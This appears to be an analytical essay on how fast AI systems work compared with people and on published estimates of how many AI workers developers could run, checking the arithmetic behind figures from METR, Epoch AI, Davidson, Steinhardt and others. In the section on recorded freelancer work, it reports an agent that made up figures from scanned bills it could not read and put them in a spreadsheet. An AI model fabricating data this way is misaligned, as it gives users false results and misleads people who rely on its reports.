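Some of the assumptions count against the models. The calculation has a person redo from scratch every task where the model's work lost to the human's, although raters most often judged GPT-5's losing work acceptable but not as good as the human's. It also includes no time for reviewing the human expert's work, which many workplaces would require. Other assumptions favor the models. The calculation ignores the harm from disastrous mistakes, and raters judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic. The tasks also came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did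 worse when it had to work out missing context.

The human time is also uncertain. *GDPval* uses 404 minutes in its speed calculation, but its summary of the same 220 tasks lists an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. With the longer time, GPT-5's multiple would be about 1.2 under the one-attempt rule and 2.0 with repeated attempts, both far below 90.

### Recording people and agents at work

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recorded people and AI agents doing the same work instead of relying on estimates. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent.

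On tasks that both sides completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. The paper's abstract gives this as "88.3% faster", which a reader could mistake for less than twice the speed. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent couldn't read the figures on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. A researcher who measured only the time until the file appeared would have counted this as a very fast success.

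On the tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 96.4% fewer actions and about 12% of the time, so each of their actions took roughly 3 times as long as a person's. This is partly because an agent can enter a whole file in one action, while a person types a phrase. The agents also wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, which people usually make by clicking and dragging. Their speed came mostly from using different methods, which a comparison of words per minute would not measure.

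The freelancers could use any software, and about a quarter of their recorded sessions involved AI tools, so the human times don't measure only unaided work. Freelancers who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who gave the whole task to an AI were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent extra time checking and repairing its work. Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over everything, which may explain part of the slowdown.

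In another test, Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person found the files and Manus did the rest, they finished the task 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which describes the length of tasks a model can complete. METR first times people on a range of tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same ones and fits a curve to show how each agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Because of its name, readers often mistake the time horizon for a measure of speed.

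The calculation uses how long people took when they succeeded and how often the agents succeeded, but not how long the agents took. A model with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes or ten hours to finish a task that takes people two hours. Running the same model on chips ten times as fast would leave its horizon unchanged, unless some of its runs had been hitting a time limit.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The newer model can probably complete somewhat longer tasks, although the uncertainty in its estimate runs from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. These horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, so they don't show that the newer model works 18% faster or that it can run for only 2 hours 42 minutes.

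A long horizon also doesn't measure total output. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or copies of an AI system could divide them up. It uses "long task" only for work such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the company running the model and the software around it. It says agents are faster because they take fewer actions, often write a program in one go, and have less to look up, as the recordings also suggest.

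### How long the tokens take

Without published run times, forecasters can try to calculate them from token counts. Epoch AI gives a figure of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for GPT-5 on METR tasks that take a person an hour. Even at 100 tokens per second, 12 times the usual estimate for inner speech, one copy of GPT-5 would need between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours to write that many.

The slow end of that range is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that agents are usually several times faster. The most likely explanation is that the token counts include input tokens. Epoch AI doesn't say whether they do, although it prices all the tokens at GPT-5's output rate of $10 per million.

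METR's token counts seem to include input, judging by its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's software normally asks a model for several possible next steps in one request. OpenAI's service didn't allow this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR reports that the software used more tokens per action as a result. Splitting one request into several shouldn't change how much the model writes, but it means sending the same input several times, so the extra tokens were probably input. If Epoch AI took its figure from METR's counts, that figure would include input too.

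Input can easily make up most of the tokens in a job, because an agent's software sends the model the whole history of the job at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens of the agent's writing and 500 tokens of tool results. The history grows by 1,000 tokens per step, so the model receives about 1.2 million tokens of input over the whole job. The agent writes 25,000 tokens, which is only 2% of the total and takes about four minutes at 100 tokens per second.

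The table shows how much this matters for a task that takes a person an hour, again at 100 tokens per second.

| Share of tokens the model writes | 100,000 tokens in total | 1 million tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10% | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 2% | 20 seconds | 3.3 minutes |

These times don't include reading the input or running tools such as test suites, so real runs would take longer. With that time added, the lower rows fit METR's "several times faster" much better than the top row does.

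Later tests with larger token budgets support the same conclusion. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Writing 5 million tokens at 100 per second would take almost 14 hours, about 5 times the model's time horizon. METR also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had to cap models at 2.5 million tokens in recent tests, because without the cap they succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. These budgets limit how many tokens a model can use in one attempt, so they can't replace Epoch AI's figure for a typical hour of work. METR warns that its own token counts can be misleading when compared across models, because of differences in software.

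Single questions are simpler to convert because the model writes much more than it reads. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on benchmark questions. Dividing the token count by the writing speed therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the waiting time. But the count varies between models. In Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model family tested in *OckBench*, larger models were more accurate and their output was up to 4.4 times shorter, so a smaller model could need to write up to 4.4 times as fast to finish at the same time.

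### Why the multiple changes with the task

Translation shows how large an AI system's speed advantage can be. Suppose a professional needs an hour to translate a 300-word page well, and a model writes the 400-token translation at 50 tokens per second without reasoning first. The model finishes in 8 seconds, which is 450 times faster. At the usual rate for inner speech, the translator would produce about 30,000 tokens of thought in that hour, 75 times as many as the model writes. If an editor then spends 15 minutes checking the model's version, the whole process is only about 4 times faster than the professional.

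Comparisons on arithmetic depend more on the tools each side can use. A model that writes out 500 tokens of working to multiply two long numbers takes 10 seconds. A person with pencil and paper might take three minutes, which makes the model 18 times faster. If both have a calculator, the model might write 30 tokens to call it, which takes 0.6 seconds, while the person takes 15 seconds to press the keys. The model is then 25 times faster, and nearly all of that gap is the difference in speed between pressing keys and writing tokens.

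AI systems can be slower than people in conversation. People switch turns in natural speech within about 100 to 200 milliseconds, while *Ultra Instinct* (2025) put the delay of leading voice assistants in mid-2025 at 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. By that measure, the assistants took 2.5 to 10 times as long as a person to respond.

The multiple can change greatly over time even on one task, as it has in chess. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers were still far slower than the best players, but now they beat the best players easily. An accurate timing of the programs in 1997 would have been a very poor forecast of their later speed.

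In *GDPval*, which covers office work, models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer. A speed multiple that is measured on short tasks and doesn't include failures is therefore likely to be too high for longer ones.

### When token counts follow human solving times

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems. According to MIT's account, there were seven types of problem, including arithmetic and puzzles about working out how one coloured grid becomes another. The study might seem to provide a quick way to convert tokens to human time.

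De Varda timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on how much work it does. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same pattern held across types of problem, with arithmetic taking the least time and the fewest tokens, and the coloured grids taking the most of both.

A correlation between how long people take to solve problems and how many tokens a model writes to solve them doesn't show that either is faster. Suppose three problems take a person 2, 10 and 60 seconds, and a model writes 100, 500 and 3,000 tokens to solve them. The correlation is perfect whether the model writes 50 tokens per second and takes as long as the person, or writes 500 per second and is 10 times faster. A model that wrote 10 times as many tokens on each problem would also have a perfect correlation,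 but at 50 tokens per second it would take 10 times as long as the person.

The speed multiple can vary from problem to problem even when the correlation is perfect. Researchers often compare the logarithms of human time and token count, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) did. Suppose the model instead writes 100, 224 and 548 tokens on the same three problems, so that its tokens grow with the square root of the human time. The logarithms are still perfectly correlated, but at 50 tokens per second the model is as fast as the person on the first problem, 2.2 times as fast on the second and 5.5 times as fast on the third.

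*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing the reasoning budget of two open OpenAI models didn't change how well their token counts correlated with human effort. The experiment covered only one family of models, so the result may not hold for others.

Part of the match may also come from question length rather than thinking. Longer questions take people longer to read, and they may lead models to write more. In the 2026 study of abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for something), question length had a correlation of 0.669 with people's response times, so length alone could account for about 45% of the variation in those times. The researchers removed this effect before comparing people with models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still showed a clear link.

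Critics have also disputed what the PNAS result implies about reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that a correlation between tokens and response times doesn't show that the two have the same cause. The original researchers replied that the models' reasoning is linked to their accuracy and reflects important features of a problem's complexity. Forecasting speed doesn't require settling this dispute. If the correlation holds, it helps predict which problems will take a model longest, but finding out how long they take still requires timing the model.

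### Tasks that only one side can do

A speed multiple can be calculated only if both the person and the AI system finish the task. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argued that this makes a general claim about thinking speed misleading. He preferred to say that an AI is faster at a specific range of tasks. Otherwise, he said, we would have to say that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

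One commenter accepted that conclusion and proposed comparing any two systems on the harder tasks that both can do. By this rule, he estimated that GPT-4 worked at about 100 times human speed on tasks both could do. The models of early 2024 couldn't do independent research, so they had no speed to compare on it. He expected later language models to do research 10 to 100 times faster than people if they could do it without a long search through many attempts.

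Another claim in the discussion was that whenever AI has managed a task, it has been far faster than people. Erdil thought this was true almost by definition, because people tend to say an AI can do something only once it beats the best humans. Nobody said that AI could play Go when programs were at the level of strong amateurs, although people could equally have said that it already played at a superhuman level, but very slowly. He accepted the weaker claim that the computing power needed to match top humans falls quickly, so AI may spend only a short time between being much slower than people and being much faster.

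The commenter's rule is sensible for forecasts about research, since a model's speed at easy tasks is weak evidence of its speed at hard ones. But an agent is likely to need the most attempts on the hardest shared tasks, so the multiple there will usually be lower and less certain. The set of shared tasks also grows as models improve. Suppose one model does one-hour tasks at 8 times human speed and can't do longer ones. Its successor does the same tasks at 16 times human speed and can also do eight-hour tasks at 3 times. Under the rule, the multiple falls from 8 to 3, although the new model is faster at everything the old one could do. Reporting a separate multiple for each length of task avoids this.

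## Checking published estimates of how many AI workers could run

Published estimates of how many AI workers one developer could run vary enormously. A single project's estimates for 2030 include both 7,800 and 6.1 billion. Many estimates start from the computing power used to train a model, which is vastly more than one copy needs to run. After training, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Other estimates start from the number of tokens a company already serves, or from what it charges for an hour's worth of work by its models.

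The computing power used in training is a total number of operations spread over months. Dividing it by the operations one copy needs in a year gives copy-years of work. But the number of copies that can work at once depends on how many operations the chips can do each second. Similarly, a payroll budget of 1,000 worker-years can pay 1,000 people for a year or 12,000 people for a month, but the second option is only possible if the office has 12,000 desks.

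For a developer that reuses its training chips, the two are linked by:

copies at once = copy-years of work ÷ years that training took

A stock of 1,000 copy-years supports 1,000 copies if training took a year, and 4,000 if it took three months, because the shorter run needed four times as many chips.

### From training compute to copies

Tom Davidson's count of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 comes from a footnote in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. It has three steps:

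3 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 4 months = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² operations per token = 3 million tokens per second

3 million ÷ 10 tokens per second for each copy = 300,000 copies

The arithmetic is correct, and dividing by the four months converts the total number of operations into a rate. The 10¹² operations per token come from the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that developers get the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per weight. For 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the rule gives a model with about 500 billion weights, and each weight takes part in two operations per token. A later summary of Davidson's estimate uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 115 days but still reports 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Those inputs would give 2 × 10¹⁸, or 200,000 copies.

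The number of operations per token is uncertain because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. According to unofficial accounts, the model has 1.76 trillion weights but uses only about a tenth of them for each token. That would reduce the operations per token to 3.5 × 10¹¹ and raise the estimated number of AI workers to about 850,000.

The calculation also assumes that chips do as much useful work when they serve a model as when they train one. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips run at 5% to 30% of their rated capacity when serving models. If training GPT-4 used 30% and serving it used 5%, the count would fall from 300,000 to 50,000. Davidson points out that the chips couldn't store 300,000 separate sets of weights, but one set can serve many tasks. He doesn't reduce the count to allow for the stored context that each task needs.

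None of this makes a copy of GPT-4 equal to a worker. Davidson counts an AI system as expert-level only if each forward pass is as useful as 0.1 seconds of an expert's thought, and he applies this standard to a hypothetical GPT-6. He assumes that each new generation has 10 times as many weights and 10 times as much training text. Training then takes 100 times as much compute and processing each token takes 10 times as much, so the number of copies grows tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. That is 100,000 times the number of human researchers, about 300, which matches the increase in workforce predicted in Planned Obsolescence.

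Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, 17 to 100 times fewer than the 10¹³ in Davidson's extrapolation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Davidson used "GPT-5" to mean a model of a certain size, and OpenAI gave the name to a different model. Still, it suggests that extrapolating operations per token from the Chinchilla rule can be wrong by more than a factor of 10 within one generation.

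Davidson also suggests that OpenAI could swap 10 million copies at human speed for 1 million at 10 times human speed, or 100,000 at 100 times. This assumes that running copies faster doesn't reduce the total work the chips can do. Under the rule that one copy running k² times as fast replaces k³ copies, the same chips would run about 316,000 copies at 10 times human speed or 10,000 at 100 times.

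Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, stops at the stock. It uses a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for estimating how much computing power it would take to train and run an AI system able to transform the economy. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run it:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

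He concludes that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Steinhardt cites him but gives the figure as 100 million.

Karnofsky's wording correctly describes the stock of training compute. But he then compares the copies with headcounts, finding that they outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one and equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Those comparisons hold for the training chips alone only if training took about a year. If it took 100 days, the chips could run 1.16 billion copies at once, but they would use up the stock in 100 days. If it took three years, they could run 106 million at once.

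The assumption that training takes 10³⁰ operations matters more. If training took 10²⁸ operations and the compute needed to run each copy stayed the same, the result would be only 3.2 million copy-years. Oddly, the more compute training takes, the larger the workforce when it ends, because the estimate treats training compute and running compute as independent. Steinhardt expects running compute to rise with the square root of training compute, which would have put the figure for 10³⁰ operations closer to 18 million. Karnofsky also assumes a tenth of the running compute in the central figure of Cotra's framework. Using that central figure, with nothing else changed, would reduce his result to 32 million.

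### A stock of work counted as a workforce

In his forecast for 2030, Steinhardt also makes a mistake when he converts a total amount of work into a number of workers, which changes his most striking result by a factor of 150.

He starts from the 3,400 years of nonstop thought that GPT-3's training compute could have produced. He expects a leading model in 2030 to use about 10²⁸ operations in training, 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. The square-root rule then multiplies the years of thought by about 180. He multiplies by another 4 because GPT-3 was too large for its training compute, which gives about 2.5 million years. He lowers this to 1.8 million years to allow for a shortage of training text, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

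Steinhardt then assumes that training takes at most 1.2 years, so the same chips could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed (1.8 million divided by 1.2). This correctly converts a total into a rate.

Later in the forecast, he writes that 1.8 million copies could run at 5 times human speed, each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. Together they would do as much work as 9 million copies at human speed, six times the 1.5 million that he derived from the training chips. Those chips could run only 300,000 copies at 5 times human speed.

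He next reduces the number of copies to make each one faster, ending with a fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed. He says 360,000 agents could then each do a year's work in three days. But under his own rule, one copy at 25 times the speed replaces 125 copies, so the 300,000 copies would become 2,400.

The recalculated rows below are not Steinhardt's. They apply his own trade-off to the 1.5 million human-speed copies.

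| Set-up | Copies at once | Speed multiple | Equivalent copies at human speed | Work to be done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, normal speed | 1.8 million | 5 | 9 million | 1.8 million years | 2.4 months |
| Recalculated, normal speed | 300,000 | 5 | 1.5 million | 1.8 million years | 1.2 years |
| Published, high speed | 360,000 | 125 | 45 million | 360,000 years | 3 days |
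| Recalculated, high speed | 2,400 | 125 | 300,000 | 360,000 years | 1.2 years |

The amounts of work are the same in both versions, and a fivefold loss of throughput does reduce 1.8 million years to 360,000. Only the time needed is wrong, because finishing in three days would take 150 times as many chips as the developer used for training. That 150 is a factor of 6 from treating years of work as copies, multiplied by a factor of 25 from the trade between copies and speed.

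More chips could make up the factor of 6 in the slower version, since Steinhardt thinks that a developer with a strong reason might increase its number of copies by another factor of 10. A training run of only 2.4 months would also make up the factor of 6, but neither change would come close to making up a factor of 150.

A follow-up post on what these speeds would mean repeated the error. It accepted the figure of 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months and calculated that matching it would take about 40 million people, more than all the world's software engineers. A reader's reply adjusted the hours that people work but not the number of copies. Over the 1.2 years that the training chips would need, matching that work would take about 6.6 million people, roughly a fifth of the post's figure of 30 million software engineers.

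### Multiplying copies by speed

Amodei predicts that millions of copies of a model will run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He supports the speed with the seconds the model takes to read and write a page, and the number of copies with the size of the clusters he expects companies to have by about 2027.

His 20 seconds per written page comes to about 20 tokens per second. That is 17 times a typist's speed, but only 1.5 to 5.6 times the speed of a person who thinks at 3.6 to 13.3 tokens per second. To reach 100 times human speed, the model would have to write 116 tokens per second compared with a typist, or 1,000 compared with a person who thinks at 10 tokens per second. His reading estimate is higher, at about 38 times human speed, but no ordinary human reading rate brings it near 100.

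We can recompute the number of copies with Davidson's method. If training runs keep growing at their historic rate, the largest run of 2027 will use about 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations. Completing it in 100 days takes 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A model sized by the Chinchilla rule would need about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per token, so the training chips could produce about 39 million tokens per second.

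At 20 tokens per second each, that is 2 million copies, so "millions" is reasonable at the writing speed Amodei describes. That estimate is much harder to defend at the speeds he predicts, even if running each copy faster doesn't reduce total throughput.

| Human rate | Copies at 10 times human speed | Copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, 1.16 tokens per second | 3.4 million | 340,000 |
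| Thinking, 10 tokens per second | 395,000 | 39,500 |

If a model used a fifth of its weights for each token, every entry would be 5 times as large. Even then, the training chips could run Amodei's million copies at 100 times human speed only if human speed means typing speed. Each of his two ranges is plausible on its own, but the chips probably couldn't run the highest number of copies at the highest speed.

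Aschenbrenner gives a larger estimate in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness. He estimates perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, running at more than 10 times human speed soon afterwards. He assumes that a token from a future system will cost about as much as one from GPT-4. Larger models cost more to run, but he expects better algorithms to offset this, and he notes that GPT-4 cost less when he wrote than GPT-3 did at its release. If the cost per token instead rose tenfold, the same budget would support 10 million human-equivalents.

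Aschenbrenner assumes that a human thinks at 100 tokens per minute, the slowest rate any of these forecasters use. At that rate, 100 million people thinking around the clock would produce 14.4 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion a day in 2025. By Aschenbrenner's unit, that is about 130 million human-equivalents, or nearly 400 million if the humans work eight-hour days. The number of tokens he forecast turned out to be realistic, but it is a poor guide to the amount of research, since nobody believes that GPT-5 was doing the work of 130 million researchers.

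The mention of higher speeds has also led to double counting. One summary of his estimate multiplies the 100 million by 10 to account for speed and arrives at billions of AI workers. But a human-equivalent already includes speed, since a copy running at 10 times human speed counts as ten people. The chips behind 100 million human-equivalents could run at most 10 million copies at that speed.

### How far the method moves the answer

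A project written for an AI safety course shows how much these estimates depend on the method. It used several methods to estimate the size of the first population of AI systems able to do any professional's work, and divided most of the results by the same four human rates. The table gives three of its calculations.

| Human rate, tokens per second | GPT-4, from tokens served in 2024 | 2030 system, cost per token rises in proportion to training compute | 2030 system, from the number of chips |
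|---|---|---|---|
| 13.33 | 675,000 | 7,800 | 19.6 million |
| 5.28 (reading) | 1.7 million | 19,700 | 49.5 million |
| 1.66 (Aschenbrenner) | 5.4 million | 62,800 | 157 million |
| 1.16 (typing) | 7.8 million | 90,200 | 225 million |

The choice of human rate changes the estimated population by a factor of about 11 within any column, and the choice of method changes it by a factor of 2,500 between the last two columns. A fourth method multiplies the tokens that GPT-4 served by the expected growth in computing power, assuming that the computing power needed per token never rises. At the fastest human rate, this gives 6.1 billion workers in 2030, which is 780,000 times the 7,800 in the table at the same rate.

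Most of the gap comes from the assumption about cost per token, which accounts for a factor of about 9,000. In the low estimate, the cost of running a model rises as fast as the cost of training it. In the high estimate, a model costs no more to run than GPT-4. The remaining factor of about 86 comes from the starting points, which are GPT-3's costs for the low estimate and the tokens that GPT-4 served for the high one. The project's writers rightly call the low estimate's method their least appealing, because no known rule makes the two costs rise at the same rate. Applying the square-root rule to the high estimate would give about 64 million, before any gains from better algorithms.

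The project then adjusts for quality with a factor called capability per token. A value of 1 means that a token of model output does as much as a token of human thought. A value of 0.001 means that the model needs 1,000 tokens to do the work of one. The formula as printed is:

compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token) = AGI population

This formula divides by the new capability factor, but it should multiply the computing power by it. With a capability of 0.001, dividing would make the population 1,000 times larger, even though each worker now needs more tokens. The project's table of results applies the factor correctly, so 49.5 million workers at reading speed become 49,500.

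Capability per token can be estimated from token counts. On software tasks that take a person an hour and about 30,000 tokens, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens, so its capability per token was between 0.03 and 0.33 of a person's. For translation, the ratio can be far above 1. A single average for all work would hide a difference of several hundred times between tasks the same model can do.

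The project finishes by averaging its estimates across all methods and years, which gives 2.8 billion workers, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest results. It then multiplies these by 3 because machines don't sleep, by 4 for the number of developers, and by 2 for the chips that training would free up, giving totals of up to 67 billion. An average of estimates for different years doesn't describe any one year, and a few results in the billions dominate it. An estimate for a single year, stated with its assumed cost per token, is more informative.

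A commenter objected that all these methods count too few chips. A developer whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid everyone else for rented computing power, so within months it might be using most of the world's chips. This is a fair criticism of the methods as estimates of how large the AI population might become. The number of training chips is a better guide to how many AI workers a developer could run in the first weeks, when it has only the hardware it already controls.

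### Starting from tokens already served

Epoch AI estimates how many tokens OpenAI was producing per day in 2025, so it doesn't have to imagine a future model. It makes this estimate in two ways.

One estimate starts from OpenAI's chips, which were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI assigns 44% of this capacity, or 480,000 H100s, to serving models. Running at 5% to 30% of their capacity, these chips do around 10²⁵ operations per day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that is 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens per day, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 trillion to 100 trillion.

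The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Other companies' use of the models through the API adds a quarter of that, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI's final figure is 19 trillion.

The two results agree well, but the usage route assumes 4,000 tokens per message. That is about 3,000 words, which is long for an average message unless it includes reasoning or input. At 1,000 tokens per message, the usage route would give 5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI checks its figure against 35 trillion tokens per day at Google. That number comes from a report of 980 trillion tokens in a month, which is closer to 32 trillion per day. The report also counts tokens processed, which would normally include what the models read.

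The next step is to divide by one person's daily tokens:

| Definition of one person's work | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech at 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on hour-long tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on hour-long tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combines these estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The midpoint of the two task-based results on a logarithmic scale is 7.6 million, so the inner-speech method seems to have little influence on the median. Weighting the task-based and inner-speech methods equally on that scale would have given about 25 million. Giving the task-based results more weight is sensible because they at least measure what GPT-5 needs to finish a piece of work.

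That makes the count of tokens per task the weakest step. If the task figures include input, as seems likely, the 19 trillion has to include it too. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes an example from METR's research in which agents working for eight hours read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000, so output was 1.7% of the total. If GPT-5 wrote the same share on the hour-long tasks and the 19 trillion contained only output, the task-based range would be 140 million to 1.4 billion workers instead of 2.4 million to 24 million. Counting input in only one of the two figures would therefore shift the result by a factor of nearly 60, while the choice between inner speech and task tokens shifts it by a factor of 33 at most.

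The range of 2.4 million to 80 million workers is the number of eight-hour days of work completed every 24 hours, not the number of copies running at once. Producing 19 trillion tokens in a day takes an average of 220 million tokens per second, which would require 4.4 million simultaneous streams at 50 tokens per second each.

Epoch AI compares its result with the older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. Its 10²⁵ operations per day are about 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second, and dividing by Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ per second for one brain gives roughly 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 60 to 70 times larger, and 80 million is about 700 to 800 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, perhaps from an earlier draft.

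Dividing by the brain's operations also gives a number of brains working around the clock, while Epoch AI's workers have eight-hour days. Converting the brains to eight-hour workers gives about 350,000, which reduces the gap with 7 million to a factor of 20. The figure for the brain is so uncertain that a gap of this size doesn't mean the estimates contradict each other.

Milkweed uses prices as a cross-check. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did work that would take a person 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human labour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so one chip could do the work of about two people. The world had the equivalent of 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, which would be enough to run 8 million AI workers at once, equal to about 1% of the world's knowledge workers.

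The same ratio gives 960,000 workers around the clock for OpenAI's 480,000 chips, or 2.9 million with eight-hour days. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's task-based range. The agreement is encouraging because the method doesn't use a human thinking rate or the number of operations per token. But it depends on the rental price of an H100. At $3 per hour instead of $12, $6 would buy two hours on a chip, and the worldwide total would fall to 2 million. Both calculations also cover only tasks that the models completed, so they leave out the computing power used by failed attempts.

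### The inputs that matter most

For each estimate, the table changes one uncertain input and leaves the others alone.

| Estimate | Published result | Input with the most influence | Result after changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in Planned Obsolescence | 300,000 copies of GPT-4 | Share of chip capacity used when serving: 5% instead of 30% | 50,000 |
| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | Several hundred million copy-years | Training compute: 10²⁸ operations instead of 10³⁰ | 3.2 million |
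| Steinhardt | 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed | Chips available at once: the training chips only | 2,400 |
| Amodei | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed of each copy: 1,000 tokens per second instead of 20 | 39,500 |
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | 100 million human-equivalents | Cost per token: ten times GPT-4's | 10 million |
| Course project, for 2030 | 6.1 billion | Cost per token: rises in proportion to training compute | 675,000 |
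| Epoch AI | 7 million workers | Tokens for an hour of human work: 30,000 to 1 million | 80 million to 2.4 million |
| Milkweed | 8 million workers worldwide | Rental price of an H100: $3 per hour instead of $12 | 2 million |

Varying the human rate over its defensible range changes a result by a factor of 3.7. The cost of running a future model and the number of tokens it needs for a task can each change the result by much more, so the human rate isn't the main source of uncertainty in most of these rows.

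### Checks for a new estimate

1. Find the original calculation. Summaries have changed the inputs of Davidson's estimate and the result of Karnofsky's.
2. Write the unit beside every number. Operations are a stock and operations per second are a rate, and copy-years are not copies.
3. Work out how many chips the fleet needs at one moment, and compare this with the number the developer has.
4. Count speed once. If the workers are human-equivalents, the total already includes it.
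5. Make sure that both sides of the division count the same tokens, whether output alone or input and reasoning as well.
6. Check whether the human works 8 hours a day or 24.
7. Repeat the calculation with human rates of 3.6 and 13.3 tokens per second, and with a cost per token ten times higher and ten times lower.
8. Apply the method to a model that already exists. If it gives a company more than 100 million researchers in 2025, it is counting tokens rather than work.

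## From thinking speed to research progress

A laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people will make progress less than 50 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and a large workforce repeats some of its own work. Takeoff forecasts therefore need a progress multiple, which is how much faster research advances with the AI systems than it would without them.

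### When only part of the work speeds up

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 70 thinking and writing and 30 waiting for experiments. An AI system that thinks and writes 50 times faster does the thinking and writing in 1.4 days. The experiments still take 30 days, so the project takes 31.4 days, about 3.2 times faster than before.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and engineers call the general formula Amdahl's law. Let the original project take one unit of time, and let a share p of it become s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster share takes p ÷ s, so:

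progress multiple = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

In the 100-day project, replacing a model 10 times faster than a person with one 50 times faster cuts the total from 37 days to 31.4. Keeping the slower model and cutting the laboratory's waiting from 30 days to 20 would save more time, bringing the total to 27 days.

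The formula assumes that researchers alternate between thinking and waiting for experiments. If they could do all their thinking while experiments ran, the original project would take 70 days and the faster one 30, a speedup of only 2.3 times. The formula also assumes that the project needs the same experiments at any thinking speed, which people who expect large gains dispute.

### Faster copies or more copies

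Adding researchers usually helps less than speeding up the ones already there. Two people may have the same idea, and everyone spends time finding out what the others did. Forecasters represent this parallelisation penalty with an exponent λ, which is normally below 1:

research output = speed × copies^λ

With λ at one half, doubling the number of copies raises output by 41%, while doubling their speed doubles it. The three fleets in the table have the same aggregate throughput. One unit of output is what one copy produces at human speed.

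| Fleet | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 8 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 100 copies at 10 times human speed | 40 | 100 | 251 | 1,000 |
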